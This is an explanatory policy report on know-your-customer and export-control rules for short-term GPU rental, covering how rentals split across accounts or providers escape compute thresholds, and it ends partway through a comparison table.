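# Short-term GPU rental and know-your-customer rules for large compute purchases

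## How GPU capacity is rented and what know-your-customer rules ask

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing power require companies that rent out AI chips to establish who their customers are. The idea comes from banking. It appeals to people who work on AI governance because training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, and most developers find it impractical to build and run their own data centers. They instead rent from compute providers, which US rules call Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) providers, so a government that wants to know who is training a powerful model can ask those providers.

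*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes such a scheme for the United States. Egan and Heim argued that renting gives a government more precise control than chip sales do, because a provider already knows how much each customer uses and can cut off a rented chip at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported one. They also expected very large customers to be easy to notice. Short-term rental puts that expectation in doubt, because a buyer may be able to assemble a great deal of computing power from rentals of a few hours or days, paying for each immediately and never dealing with a salesperson.

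### GPU-hours, FLOP and clusters

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Rentals are measured in GPU-hours. *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a client note on compute trading from the law firm Cahill, defines a GPU-hour as the exclusive use of one specified GPU for one hour. The GPU model matters because Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200 do different amounts of work in an hour. Even on one model, the output varies with numerical precision, memory, software and the links between chips.

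So a rule about the size of training runs usually needs another unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers (a "floating-point operation"), and the total number of FLOP that go into training measures how big the training run was. FLOP per second, confusingly written FLOP/s, is the speed of a chip. The two connect through a short formula:

total FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × share of peak speed achieved

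A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s that achieves 40 percent of it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A provider can get the hours from its invoices and the peak speed from the chip's data sheet, but it has to estimate the percentage of peak speed achieved. Egan and Heim thought a compute threshold (an amount of compute above which a duty applies) was practical to administer because providers bill by the hour and can therefore estimate a customer's total compute without looking at the customer's code or data.

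The compute a customer rents differs somewhat from the compute that goes into a model. Developers run trials and start again, and Egan and Heim estimate that the total compute is perhaps two to four times what the training run itself uses. Customers also rent the same chips to run finished models, which is called inference, and a provider can't always tell inference from training.

A training run repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Developers of large models split this work among many GPUs. Each GPU processes part of the data or part of the model, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. Slow connections leave expensive GPUs idle, so developers have preferred one big cluster with fast internal links to the same number of GPUs in scattered places. This was convenient for regulators because few companies can supply such a cluster, and a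 customer who wants one has to ask for it.

### Ways to get hold of GPUs

A developer can buy chips outright. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS*, another law firm's guide, describes a chain that runs from chip makers through server manufacturers, who act as authorized resellers of the hardware, to compute providers and finally their customers. With demand above supply, small buyers struggle to get chips at all, and providers do better because they pool many customers' needs into large, predictable orders. (The word "reseller" has a second use that matters more for KYC: a company that rents capacity from a provider and rents it on to others. The provider's customer is then the reseller, and whoever uses the chips is a step removed.)

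The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks prices for on-demand GPU rental and for contracts of one month to five years, as described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large compute provider, can pay by the second for machines started on demand or get a lower price by committing to one or three years of use, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*.

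GPU providers that have spent heavily on hardware prefer long contracts with firm payment obligations. Their lenders prefer them even more, because the payments service the debt. Buyers would rather stay flexible while chips get better and cheaper. In mid-2025, Squire Patton Boggs' *Making GPUs Work For You* (2025) described a buyer's market in which agreements of one to three years were reportedly becoming much rarer. The firm compared this with liquefied natural gas, where sellers once insisted on long, rigid contracts to finance their plants and a short-term market grew only as supply increased. A&O Shearman describes a shortage, which would favor sellers. The share of capacity rented on short terms probably changes with supply, so a rule designed around today's mix could quickly become outdated.

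AWS rents whole clusters for a few days or weeks under the name Capacity Blocks. This product falls between the one-second rental and the three-year commitment, and it matters a good deal for KYC. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* lists terms of one to 14 days, or a multiple of seven days up to 182. The customer states how many machines it needs and when, and AWS offers a fixed price based on supply and demand at that moment. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* adds that a block can begin in as little as 30 minutes and that AWS places its machines close together for fast networking. Yun wrote in the product announcement on AWS's news blog that the company charges the full price at purchase.

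A customer can hold at most 256 machines in such blocks on any one date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine, the usual number for the larger types. AWS counts this limit across all the accounts in a customer's "organization", meaning accounts the customer has linked. Adding up one customer's rentals across accounts is evidently routine when the customer declares the connection.

Other sellers auction GPU time in blocks of days or weeks. Whether the buyer is identified depends on whether the auction platform checks bidders before admitting them and whether the company that owns the GPUs learns who won, more than on the auction format itself.

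### Two meanings of "spot"

In commodity trading, a spot market is one where settlement, meaning both payment and delivery, happens immediately. Compute is delivered over the length of the rental, so immediate delivery means that access starts right away. Spot rental here means renting GPU capacity for hours or days at the current market price, with immediate payment and access. A Capacity Block that starts in half an hour qualifies, but one booked eight weeks ahead is a short-term forward contract, an agreement today for capacity later, even though the customer has already paid.

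Cloud companies use "spot" in a narrower sense. AWS's *Spot Instances* describes a Spot Instance as spare capacity, sold at a steep discount, that Amazon can take back with two minutes' warning. Amazon sets the price and adjusts it gradually. In 2017, according to AWS's *How Spot Instances Work*, customers instead bid for machines and could lose them when the changing price rose above their bid. Spot Instances suit work that can stop and resume, but they are poorly suited to a training run in which thousands of GPUs must stay synchronized.

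A customer who rents an uninterruptible cluster for a week at the going rate is making a spot rental in the trader's sense, but is not using a Spot Instance. Here, "spot" has the trader's meaning unless otherwise stated, and "interruptible" refers to the discount tier.

### Private contracts and futures

In an over-the-counter contract, unlike a spot rental, one seller and one buyer negotiate the terms privately. They can settle the exact GPU model, the cluster's size, location and internal links, the start date and the remedies for failure, and they don't publish any of these terms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, said in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that its preliminary understanding is that these contracts carry most of the economic value in compute. Semafor's *The future of AI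 is an AI futures market* reports that companies compiling GPU price indexes use smaller providers' spot prices because the largest firms keep their contracts private.

The terms of a private contract are hidden from the market, but the seller has usually looked closely at the customer. A provider that will depend on one customer's payments for two years wants to know whether that customer can pay, and A&O Shearman reports that providers are stepping up due diligence both when they take a customer on and afterwards. In spot rental, the price may be public, but a seller who is paid in advance has much less commercial reason to ask who is paying.

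A cash-settled future pays out the change in a price and delivers no computing capacity, so the buyer can't use it to train anything. News about "compute markets" often conflates it with contracts that do deliver capacity. *The new currency for the AI economy*, from the exchange operator CME Group, describes a planned contract on 730 GPU-hours, about one month of one GPU, that settles against an index of H100 rental prices. If a startup buys one at $2.50 per GPU-hour and the index ends at $3.00, it gains 730 × $0.50, or $365, which offsets its higher rental bill. CME had hoped to launch in early October 2026, but Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that approval would not come in time. Srinivasan's (2026) *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* noted that other exchanges were also still seeking permission in mid-November.

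A privately negotiated contract may or may not deliver computing capacity. Cahill et al. mention an over-the-counter swap from May 2026 in which the parties exchange only cash. They also describe an "exchange for physical", in which a trader hands over a futures position and receives a privately agreed capacity commitment. A KYC rule for compute becomes relevant only when somebody gets access to chips.

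### What KYC consists of

US banks' KYC duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces. Egan and Heim used these duties as their model, and most carry over to compute with little change.

*Identification* means collecting the customer's details, which for a company are its name, registered address, directors and tax number. *Verification* means checking those details against a source the customer doesn't control, such as a government registry. A sign-up form that collects a name and a payment card provides some identification and perhaps no verification.

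If the customer on the contract is a shell company, with no business of its own, the seller has to identify its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

*Record-keeping* lets investigators reconstruct events later, and Egan and Heim propose that providers record refusals as well as rentals. *Reporting* means telling the government about some cases without being asked. Banks report suspicious activity, and they report large transactions whether suspicious or not. Under the proposal, compute providers would report customers who match high-risk profiles that the government draws up.

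Banks must also keep monitoring customers after the first check and scrutinize riskier ones more closely. Under a similar rule for compute, providers would watch for customers who use more than the project they described would need. Providers would rely on coarse signals such as chip-hours and cluster type, because they promise customers privacy and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is running.

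A know-your-customer duty needs a trigger, which could be opening an account, placing a large order, or passing a total amount of compute. Egan and Heim chose the total and set it at about the scale of the largest models of 2023. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without being checked. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly. GPUs were scarce, so a big customer had to request them in advance, and it would want them in one large linked cluster. Purchases worth tens of millions of dollars also normally went through a sales team, which would make sure the provider got paid.

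That description was reasonable for 2023. Customers can now prepay for a cluster that starts within 30 minutes, which weakens the points about advance requests and sales teams, at least for up to a couple of thousand GPUs at a time. The preference for linked machines still holds, but a customer can now rent them for a week and then rent them again.

### Two buyers, and three ways to escape

Suppose two companies each use 1,000 GPUs around the clock for two years, or about 17.5 million GPU-hours each. Company A signs a single private lease. Company B rents 1,000 GPUs for one day at a time, 730 times, so each rental is 24,000 GPU-hours. A know-your-customer rule triggered by opening an account treats both companies the same, however long their rentals last. A rule triggered by a large order could easily apply to A's lease and to none of B's rentals. A rule triggered by total compute applies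 to both, but only if someone adds up B's rentals, which is called aggregation. If B stays with one provider, that provider has the figures to do this, but if B splits its rentals equally among five, each provider sees only a fifth of the total.

People say that B "escapes" the rule in all these cases, even though the cases need different remedies. Sometimes the rule does not apply because it covers only orders above a certain size, and B's are smaller. In that case nobody has done anything wrong, and only changing the rule's wording would help.

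The rule does apply in the case of the five providers, but no seller can see the facts that would show it. A reseller or shell company between the buyer and the provider hides those facts too. Heavier fines on honest sellers would not help, because they lack the necessary information. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share this information with one another, but warned that US antitrust law might hinder competitors from doing so.

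A rule can also fail because someone ignores it, even though it applies and the facts are available. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

The same conduct can move from one of these classes to another when the law changes. Bank customers responded to a $10,000 reporting threshold by structuring, which means splitting a large transaction into several small ones that fall outside the reporting rule. Congress then made structuring a crime. Buyer and seller can also fall into different classes in the same transaction. A customer who presents forged company papers has broken the law, while a provider that checked them with due care has complied with it but still doesn't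 know who is using its GPUs.

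## What the proposed identification rules count

The United States first set out to identify cloud customers because of short rentals, but the concern then was hacking, not AI. Foreign hackers would rent American servers, use them in an attack, and move to new ones before investigators could get records from the provider. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) links the order to the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which hackers with ties to Russia got into US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services.

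Counting accounts made sense for that purpose. A hacker needs very little computing power, so a threshold based on quantity would have missed nearly everyone the order was aimed at.

The order's deadline for a proposal was July 18, 2021, and Commerce missed it by two and a half years. Allison and Triolo say industry pushback stalled the work. The draft reached the White House for review in August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2024), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. During that review, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It told Commerce to require reports when foreign customers train large models on rented US capacity, and to make foreign resellers check their customers too.

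### Opening an account

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, proposed a rule under both orders in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). To see how the rule would treat a short rental, suppose a foreign company signs up with a US provider, rents 64 GPUs for one day and never comes back.

The proposed rule covers that company. It defines an account as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person", with a record of the transactions, and sets no minimum length, price or number of chips. A seller might argue that one prepaid rental to a walk-in buyer is not a "formal business relationship", but that argument looks weak because free trials also count.

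Before opening the account, the provider has to collect the company's name, place of business, jurisdiction of incorporation, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. It also has to record the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. It then has to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The same requirements apply to foreign beneficial owners, a term the rule defines as FinCEN does. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome.

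The proposed rule requires providers to verify customers before opening an account, but it also requires each provider to write down the terms on which a customer may use an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. A three-day check matters little for a customer with a two-year lease, but a one-day customer who gets access during the check will finish the rental before the check is complete. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow access before verification, so the draft leaves the question unsettled. Sellers who promise a cluster within minutes would have a strong commercial interest in allowing it.

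The provider keeps its records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. This suits the original purpose, since investigators of a hack usually start work after the server is gone.

If the customer is Company B, with its 730 one-day rentals, there is still only one account. The provider has to check periodically that B's details are still accurate, but it doesn't verify them again at each rental, and the account duty doesn't require it to add up the rentals. The government could find out who B is, but this duty would give it no indication of how much compute B had used.

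The proposed rule exempts an account when the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, which includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. An American startup with American owners is therefore exempt for a rental of any length or size, although the provider must still use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be a US person. A Delaware company with a foreign owner of 25 percent or more is still covered. Executive Order 13984 dealt only with foreign threats, so anyone who wants to oversee AI development in general needs a different legal basis.

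A US reseller counts as a provider itself, though it may adopt the identification program of the company it buys from. A foreign reseller must run a program that meets the same standard, and its US supplier must certify that program to Commerce every year. If the supplier knows that the reseller hasn't fixed a problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days. The supplier mostly sends Commerce a description of the reseller's program, and the reseller keeps the customers' names. If a foreign buyer rents from a provider and two of its resellers, all three companies will identify the buyer, but none has to check whether the buyer also rents from the others. The rule doesn't cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

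### Reporting a training run

Separately, the proposed rule would require a US provider to report to Commerce within 15 days when it has "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the chip model, and the precautions protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

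Which models count depends on technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish later and update as needed. Until then, Executive Order 14110 covered models whose training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At the 10^15 FLOP/s per chip used earlier, such a cluster would have about 100,000 chips, nearly fifty times AWS's limit on one customer's Capacity Blocks.

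The order didn't make clear whether the provider's whole cluster counts or only the part the customer rents. If only the rented part counts, no Capacity Blocks customer could reach the threshold. Either way, a training run spread over several smaller data centers isn't covered, however much compute it uses in total.

California's legislature used the same cluster figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required operators of clusters that large to identify any customer using enough compute to train a very large model. A seller whose clusters hold a few hundred GPUs would not have had to identify anyone.

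In the Commerce proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and Commerce could infer it from a provider's deliberate avoidance of the facts. It is less clear whether a provider has knowledge if its invoices add up to a large total but no one has added them up.

A single one-day rental of 64 GPUs can't produce a model of this size, so by itself it gives the provider nothing to report. One of Commerce's examples partly applies to a series of rentals. In it, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the model is at first too small to count. The transaction becomes reportable if, during the work, the company gains reason to believe that the model will meet the technical conditions. A provider that has just sold the same customer a 400th consecutive day on 1,000 GPUs might well have reason to believe this, though one that has sold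 it only a fifth of those days probably doesn't.

The draft has no provision for adding up a customer's separate purchases. But it does require each provider to tell Commerce what tools it uses to detect large training runs, and Commerce asked commenters which red flags should create a presumption that such a run was happening. A high total across a customer's purchases would have been an obvious red flag to suggest.

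The i2Coalition, a trade group of internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on what customers certify about their own models. This would be cheap, and fast enough for spot rental, where customers could tick a box at checkout. It could also give providers a reason not to look at their own billing records, which are the best evidence they have that doesn't depend on the customer's word.

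### Where the proposal stands

The proposed rules are not in force. Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of 2024, but none were issued that year. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the document as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the government had still taken few steps to stop Chinese companies from using restricted US chips remotely.

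The proposal is based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but Executive Order 13984 is still in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extends the emergency underlying Executive Order 13984 for another year. It names 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency and notes a revocation only for 14110.

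Commerce could therefore still finish the account rules. The order that called for the training reports and gave the explicit instruction about foreign resellers is no longer in force, though Executive Order 13984 mentions "sub-lessees" and might cover those resellers. Any final rule would probably face questions about its legal basis because, as Allison and Triolo point out, both orders rely heavily on a 1970s emergency-powers law that some scholars thought presidents were overusing.

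The US government has meanwhile turned to export controls. An interim rule in effect since November 19, 2026 covers data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Adding up a customer's compute

Egan and Heim's total-compute threshold would cover very large users, including American ones. They suggested starting at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly. It could lower the threshold as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, or raise it if society learns to cope with such models.

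Egan and Heim acknowledge that the total is known only after the chips have run. A provider that signs a two-year lease for 1,000 GPUs can roughly estimate the customer's final total on the first day. When a customer rents by the day, the provider knows the total so far but not whether the customer will rent again. The warnings at 50 and 80 percent are meant for this case. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it from the start, so a warning would identify the few who mattered.

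Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and Company B rents all its GPUs from one provider. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 GPUs perform about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. B reaches the 50 percent warning after about 289 days, the 80 percent warning after 463, and the threshold after 579, so the provider has months to find out who B is.

A customer with 20,000 such GPUs goes from 80 percent of the threshold to the threshold itself in under six days. A warning set as a share of the threshold therefore gives the least notice of the fastest customers, the ones a regulator would most want to hear about early. If B divides its rentals equally among five providers, each will have supplied only about a quarter of the threshold by the end of the two years, too little to trigger a warning at any of them.

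Egan and Heim's proposal sometimes applies the threshold to customers and sometimes to projects. If it applies to a customer's total, a company that runs a popular chatbot on rented GPUs might eventually cross it through inference alone. Counting by project avoids this, but the provider then needs to know which rentals belong to the same project, and for a series of one-day rentals it may have only the customer's word. The proposal also doesn't set a period for the count. A total that never resets will eventually put any steady customer over the threshold, while one that resets every year would miss B, which uses about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in twelve months.

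Egan and Heim also proposed combining their scheme with Executive Order 13984, with a light check on every customer and thorough due diligence above the threshold. This looks like the best arrangement so far for short-term rental. The provider would already have the customer's name when the first warning came, and could spend the remaining time on the harder questions of who owns the company and what it is doing with the GPUs.

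### Putting the duty on the developer

Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, avoid the problem of adding up rentals by requiring the model's developer to count the compute used. The 2023 draft that Egan and Heim described had no compute threshold, but the Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that it will. The cumulative total includes compute used before release for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for generating synthetic training data.

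California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also counts later fine-tuning toward it. Its stricter requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under both laws, how the developer got the compute doesn't matter. Company B's total would be the same whether it signed one lease, made 730 one-day rentals or used its own GPUs. B is also the only party with records of all its rentals, across all sellers.

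B has to report itself. A developer that hides behind a shell company when it rents GPUs is unlikely to notify the Commission, and neither law's threshold requires the seller to report anything. The EU duties also depend on placing a model on the European market, so they may never apply to a model that its developer keeps for private use. In practice, regulators need both the developer's count and the seller's records, because a regulator with only the developers' reports has no easy way to find out who failed to send one.

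### Cost, privacy and false papers

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide largely because the Commerce Department had no data on how many US telecommunications resellers resell cloud capacity. The low estimate assumes 25 affected providers, and the high estimate adds all 1,812 of those resellers.

Identifying and verifying a customer and filing the record takes an estimated 20 minutes of staff time. That expense is negligible on a two-year lease, but it exceeds the $2.50 a provider would take in from renting out one GPU for an hour.

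Commerce replied that many providers already collect most of this information, that each could design a program to suit its own business, and that resellers could use their supplier's program. It refused to exempt small firms, saying attackers could then get in through them. Egan and Heim would limit the expensive checks to customers who spend tens of millions of dollars. Their approach is better on cost, provided that someone adds up the small purchases. An account rule does burden casual customers, but the provider bears the cost only once per account, and a regular customer's business soon covers it.

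Most privacy concerns came from abroad. Allison and Triolo cite a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow other countries' development of AI. Egan and Heim reply that billing data is enough for their scheme.

This seems right for identities and totals. It is less persuasive for Commerce's training reports, which would include any security incidents in the past four years that exposed model weights, because a provider could hardly know about those without asking the customer. Allison and Triolo propose instead that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. US providers would only confirm that a notification had taken place.

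When Commerce first asked for comments, in 2021, some respondents said the checks would be useless because malicious actors could get around them. At the time, providers normally required only an email address and a means of payment. The proposed rule would require considerably more, and even if a customer passes the check with a false identity, the provider still has payment details and IP addresses on file. Egan and Heim say so few customers would cross the threshold they propose that a government team could investigate each one, with spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

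These replies are much stronger for training than for hacking. A hacker needs a false identity for a few hours, while a developer spending $50 million needs one that holds up through months of payments as evidence accumulates in the provider's records. Short-term rental weakens this advantage if the buyer can keep opening new accounts. Commerce seems to have recognized this risk, since its proposal would have required providers to explain how they would stop foreign customers who failed verification from opening new accounts.

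The table compares the possible triggers. The last column matters most for a buyer like Company B.

| Trigger | Where it appears | Does a one-day rental fall inside? | Does anyone add up many short rentals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Executive Order 13984; Commerce's 2024 proposal | Yes, if the customer or a beneficial owner is foreign; free trials count | No |
| Order size | Not a legal trigger in these proposals; Egan and Heim expected sales teams to notice large orders | Only if that one order is large | No |
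| Cluster size | Stopgap definition in Executive Order 14110 (revoked); SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only on a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, and both texts also set a minimum amount of compute | Not across smaller data centers |
| Customer total | Egan and Heim | It counts toward the total but would rarely reach the threshold alone | Yes within one provider; across providers only if they share data |
| Training run, reported by the provider | Commerce's 2024 proposal, under Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Only if the provider knows it is part of a large run by a foreign customer | Only if the provider connects the rentals |
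| Training run, reported by the developer | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Yes, as part of a run above the threshold | Yes, the developer does |

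## What US export controls say about rented compute

Export controls give the US government another way to find out who is renting GPUs, and unlike Commerce's account rules, they are in force. But they apply to an item as it passes from owner to owner, rather than to the relationship between a seller and a customer, as KYC rules do. Renting out a GPU doesn't change its owner, so for many years rentals were almost entirely outside the controls.

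### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, restrict the movement of goods, software and technical know-how. A company exports a GPU when it ships it abroad. If a customer in Shanghai rents a GPU in Tokyo, the customer sends instructions and receives results over the internet, but the chip stays in Tokyo and nothing on the list of controlled items moves.

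BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts this history and adds that BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A foreign customer could run a program on an American server without it counting as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

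Sales of advanced AI chips, by contrast, have required an export license since November 17, 2023, if the buyer is headquartered in China, wherever in the world it takes delivery, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The same applies if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement also covers Macau and the rest of "Country Group D:5", the list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes.

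This requirement remained in force after May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance in which BIS explained that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

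A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a US license to buy an H100 server but could generally rent the same server from a data center there. The exporter had to find out who the buyer's parent company was, while the data center usually had no export-control reason to ask who owned its customer.

### Exceptions for some uses and some chips

BIS narrowed this gap a little on May 13, 2025, with a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that an exporter may need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign compute provider if the exporter knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered providers that already had the chips and later used them this way, and Americans who helped with the training.

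The statement had no compute threshold, so in principle renting a few GPUs for a day could fall under it. But whether it applied depended on knowing what the model was for. A provider that sees only chip-hours and cluster type can hardly tell a military model from a commercial one, and it learns even less about a customer who rents for a day.

BIS issued guidance the same day listing warning signs of possible chip diversion. One is a data center that can't show it has the power, cooling or floor space for the hardware it has ordered. This is a good test of whether a data center is real, but it is of little use to the data center for judging its own customers, who don't need a building.

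License conditions go further, but they bind only a few companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips to China. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. According to the version on display at the Federal Register, applicants must also list remote users who are in China or certain other countries, or whose parent companies are headquartered there.

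A data center with three long-term tenants can draw up such a list when it applies, but a spot seller doesn't yet know who its future customers will be. It could promise to screen them as they arrive, as the KYC condition requires, but it couldn't vouch for particular customers in advance.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The interim rule of November 19, 2026 deals with rentals much more directly. It followed concern that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in third countries. BIS's press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) puts it. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI since Executive Order 14434.)

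The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates remote access through controls on the chips. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will give "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to an entity that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The same requirement applies to shipping the chips from one foreign country to another and to transferring them within a foreign country. BIS will review applications case by case.

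AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's work on the rule, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. This fairly describes the rule's effect, but the license is still for the chip. Wiley Rein reads the rule as keeping BIS's old position on cloud services while greatly narrowing what that position covers.

The rule also covers changes in how chips are used after delivery, which a control on shipments alone would miss. If a foreign data center starts supplying significant compute to a covered company after the chips have arrived, the data center's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer", must get a license, but the customer does not. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the party making the transfer had no part in the original purchase.

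The United States claims authority over these chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them and a data center in Japan buys them, because the factory uses American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps this worldwide scope. The rule also drops the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, so a US chip is still controlled when it is built into a foreign server.

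The rule probably does not cover data centers inside the United States. BIS refers once to data centers "wherever located", but its summary refers to "overseas" ones, and the acts that require a license all involve a foreign country: sending a chip out of the United States, moving it between two foreign countries, or transferring it within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia causes none of these. If this reading is correct, American providers with American data centers, the companies Commerce's 2024 proposal would have covered, still have no general duty to identify such a customer, while a provider in Japan now has a strong reason to do so.

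Separately, the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent, are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. For everyone else, the license requirement lets BIS ask about a data center's customers before the chips arrive and write KYC conditions into the license, as it did in January.

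### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The chip used as an example earlier, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 1,000 trillion operations per second. If it works on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is

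1,000 × 16 = 16,000

and it takes 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 such chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's H100 is very close to this. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so some 330 of them are enough.

This threshold is far lower than the one for a cluster in Executive Order 14110, which would have needed about 100,000 of the example chips. A short-term rental could reach it. One AWS customer can hold 2,048 GPUs in Capacity Blocks, which would be nearly three times the threshold if they were H100s in a foreign data center.

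TPP measures speed, so it doesn't depend on how many days a customer keeps the chips. The obvious way to apply the threshold is therefore to ask how much capacity covered customers can use at one time. A spot seller might object that a "significant volume" of computing power suggests something that builds up over weeks, and that a one-day rental is too small to count. But adding up TPP over time would be strange, because a customer who rented 100 chips on each of eight separate days would exceed the threshold after using less compute than 750 chips provide in 26 hours.

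BIS's explanation is less clear about whose use counts together. It refers both to access for "an entity" and to compute for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rented 100 H100s from the same data center, together they would have about 16,000,000 TPP, which is over the threshold, but each would have only about 1,600,000. Morrison Foerster describes the test in the plural, as access that exceeds the threshold at a data center, while Wiley Rein describes it in the singular.

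The answer determines how widely an operator has to apply KYC checks. If BIS counts each company's capacity separately, an operator can limit its checks to customers who want several hundred GPUs. If BIS counts all covered companies together, the operator has to know where every customer is headquartered, even those who rent a single machine for an afternoon, since any of them might count toward the total. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity, which suggests that the firm expects argument over both.

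### One lease, daily rentals and several data centers

In this example, Companies A and B still each use 1,000 GPUs around the clock for two years, but both are now headquartered in China and rent in Japan. For the table, we assume the example chip, no other covered customers, and a threshold that applies to capacity in use at one time.

| Rental | GPUs in each data center | TPP in each data center | Over the threshold? |
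|---|---|---|---|
| A's two-year lease | 1,000 | 16,000,000 | Yes |
| B's 730 one-day rentals from one data center | 1,000 | 16,000,000 | Yes, from the first day |
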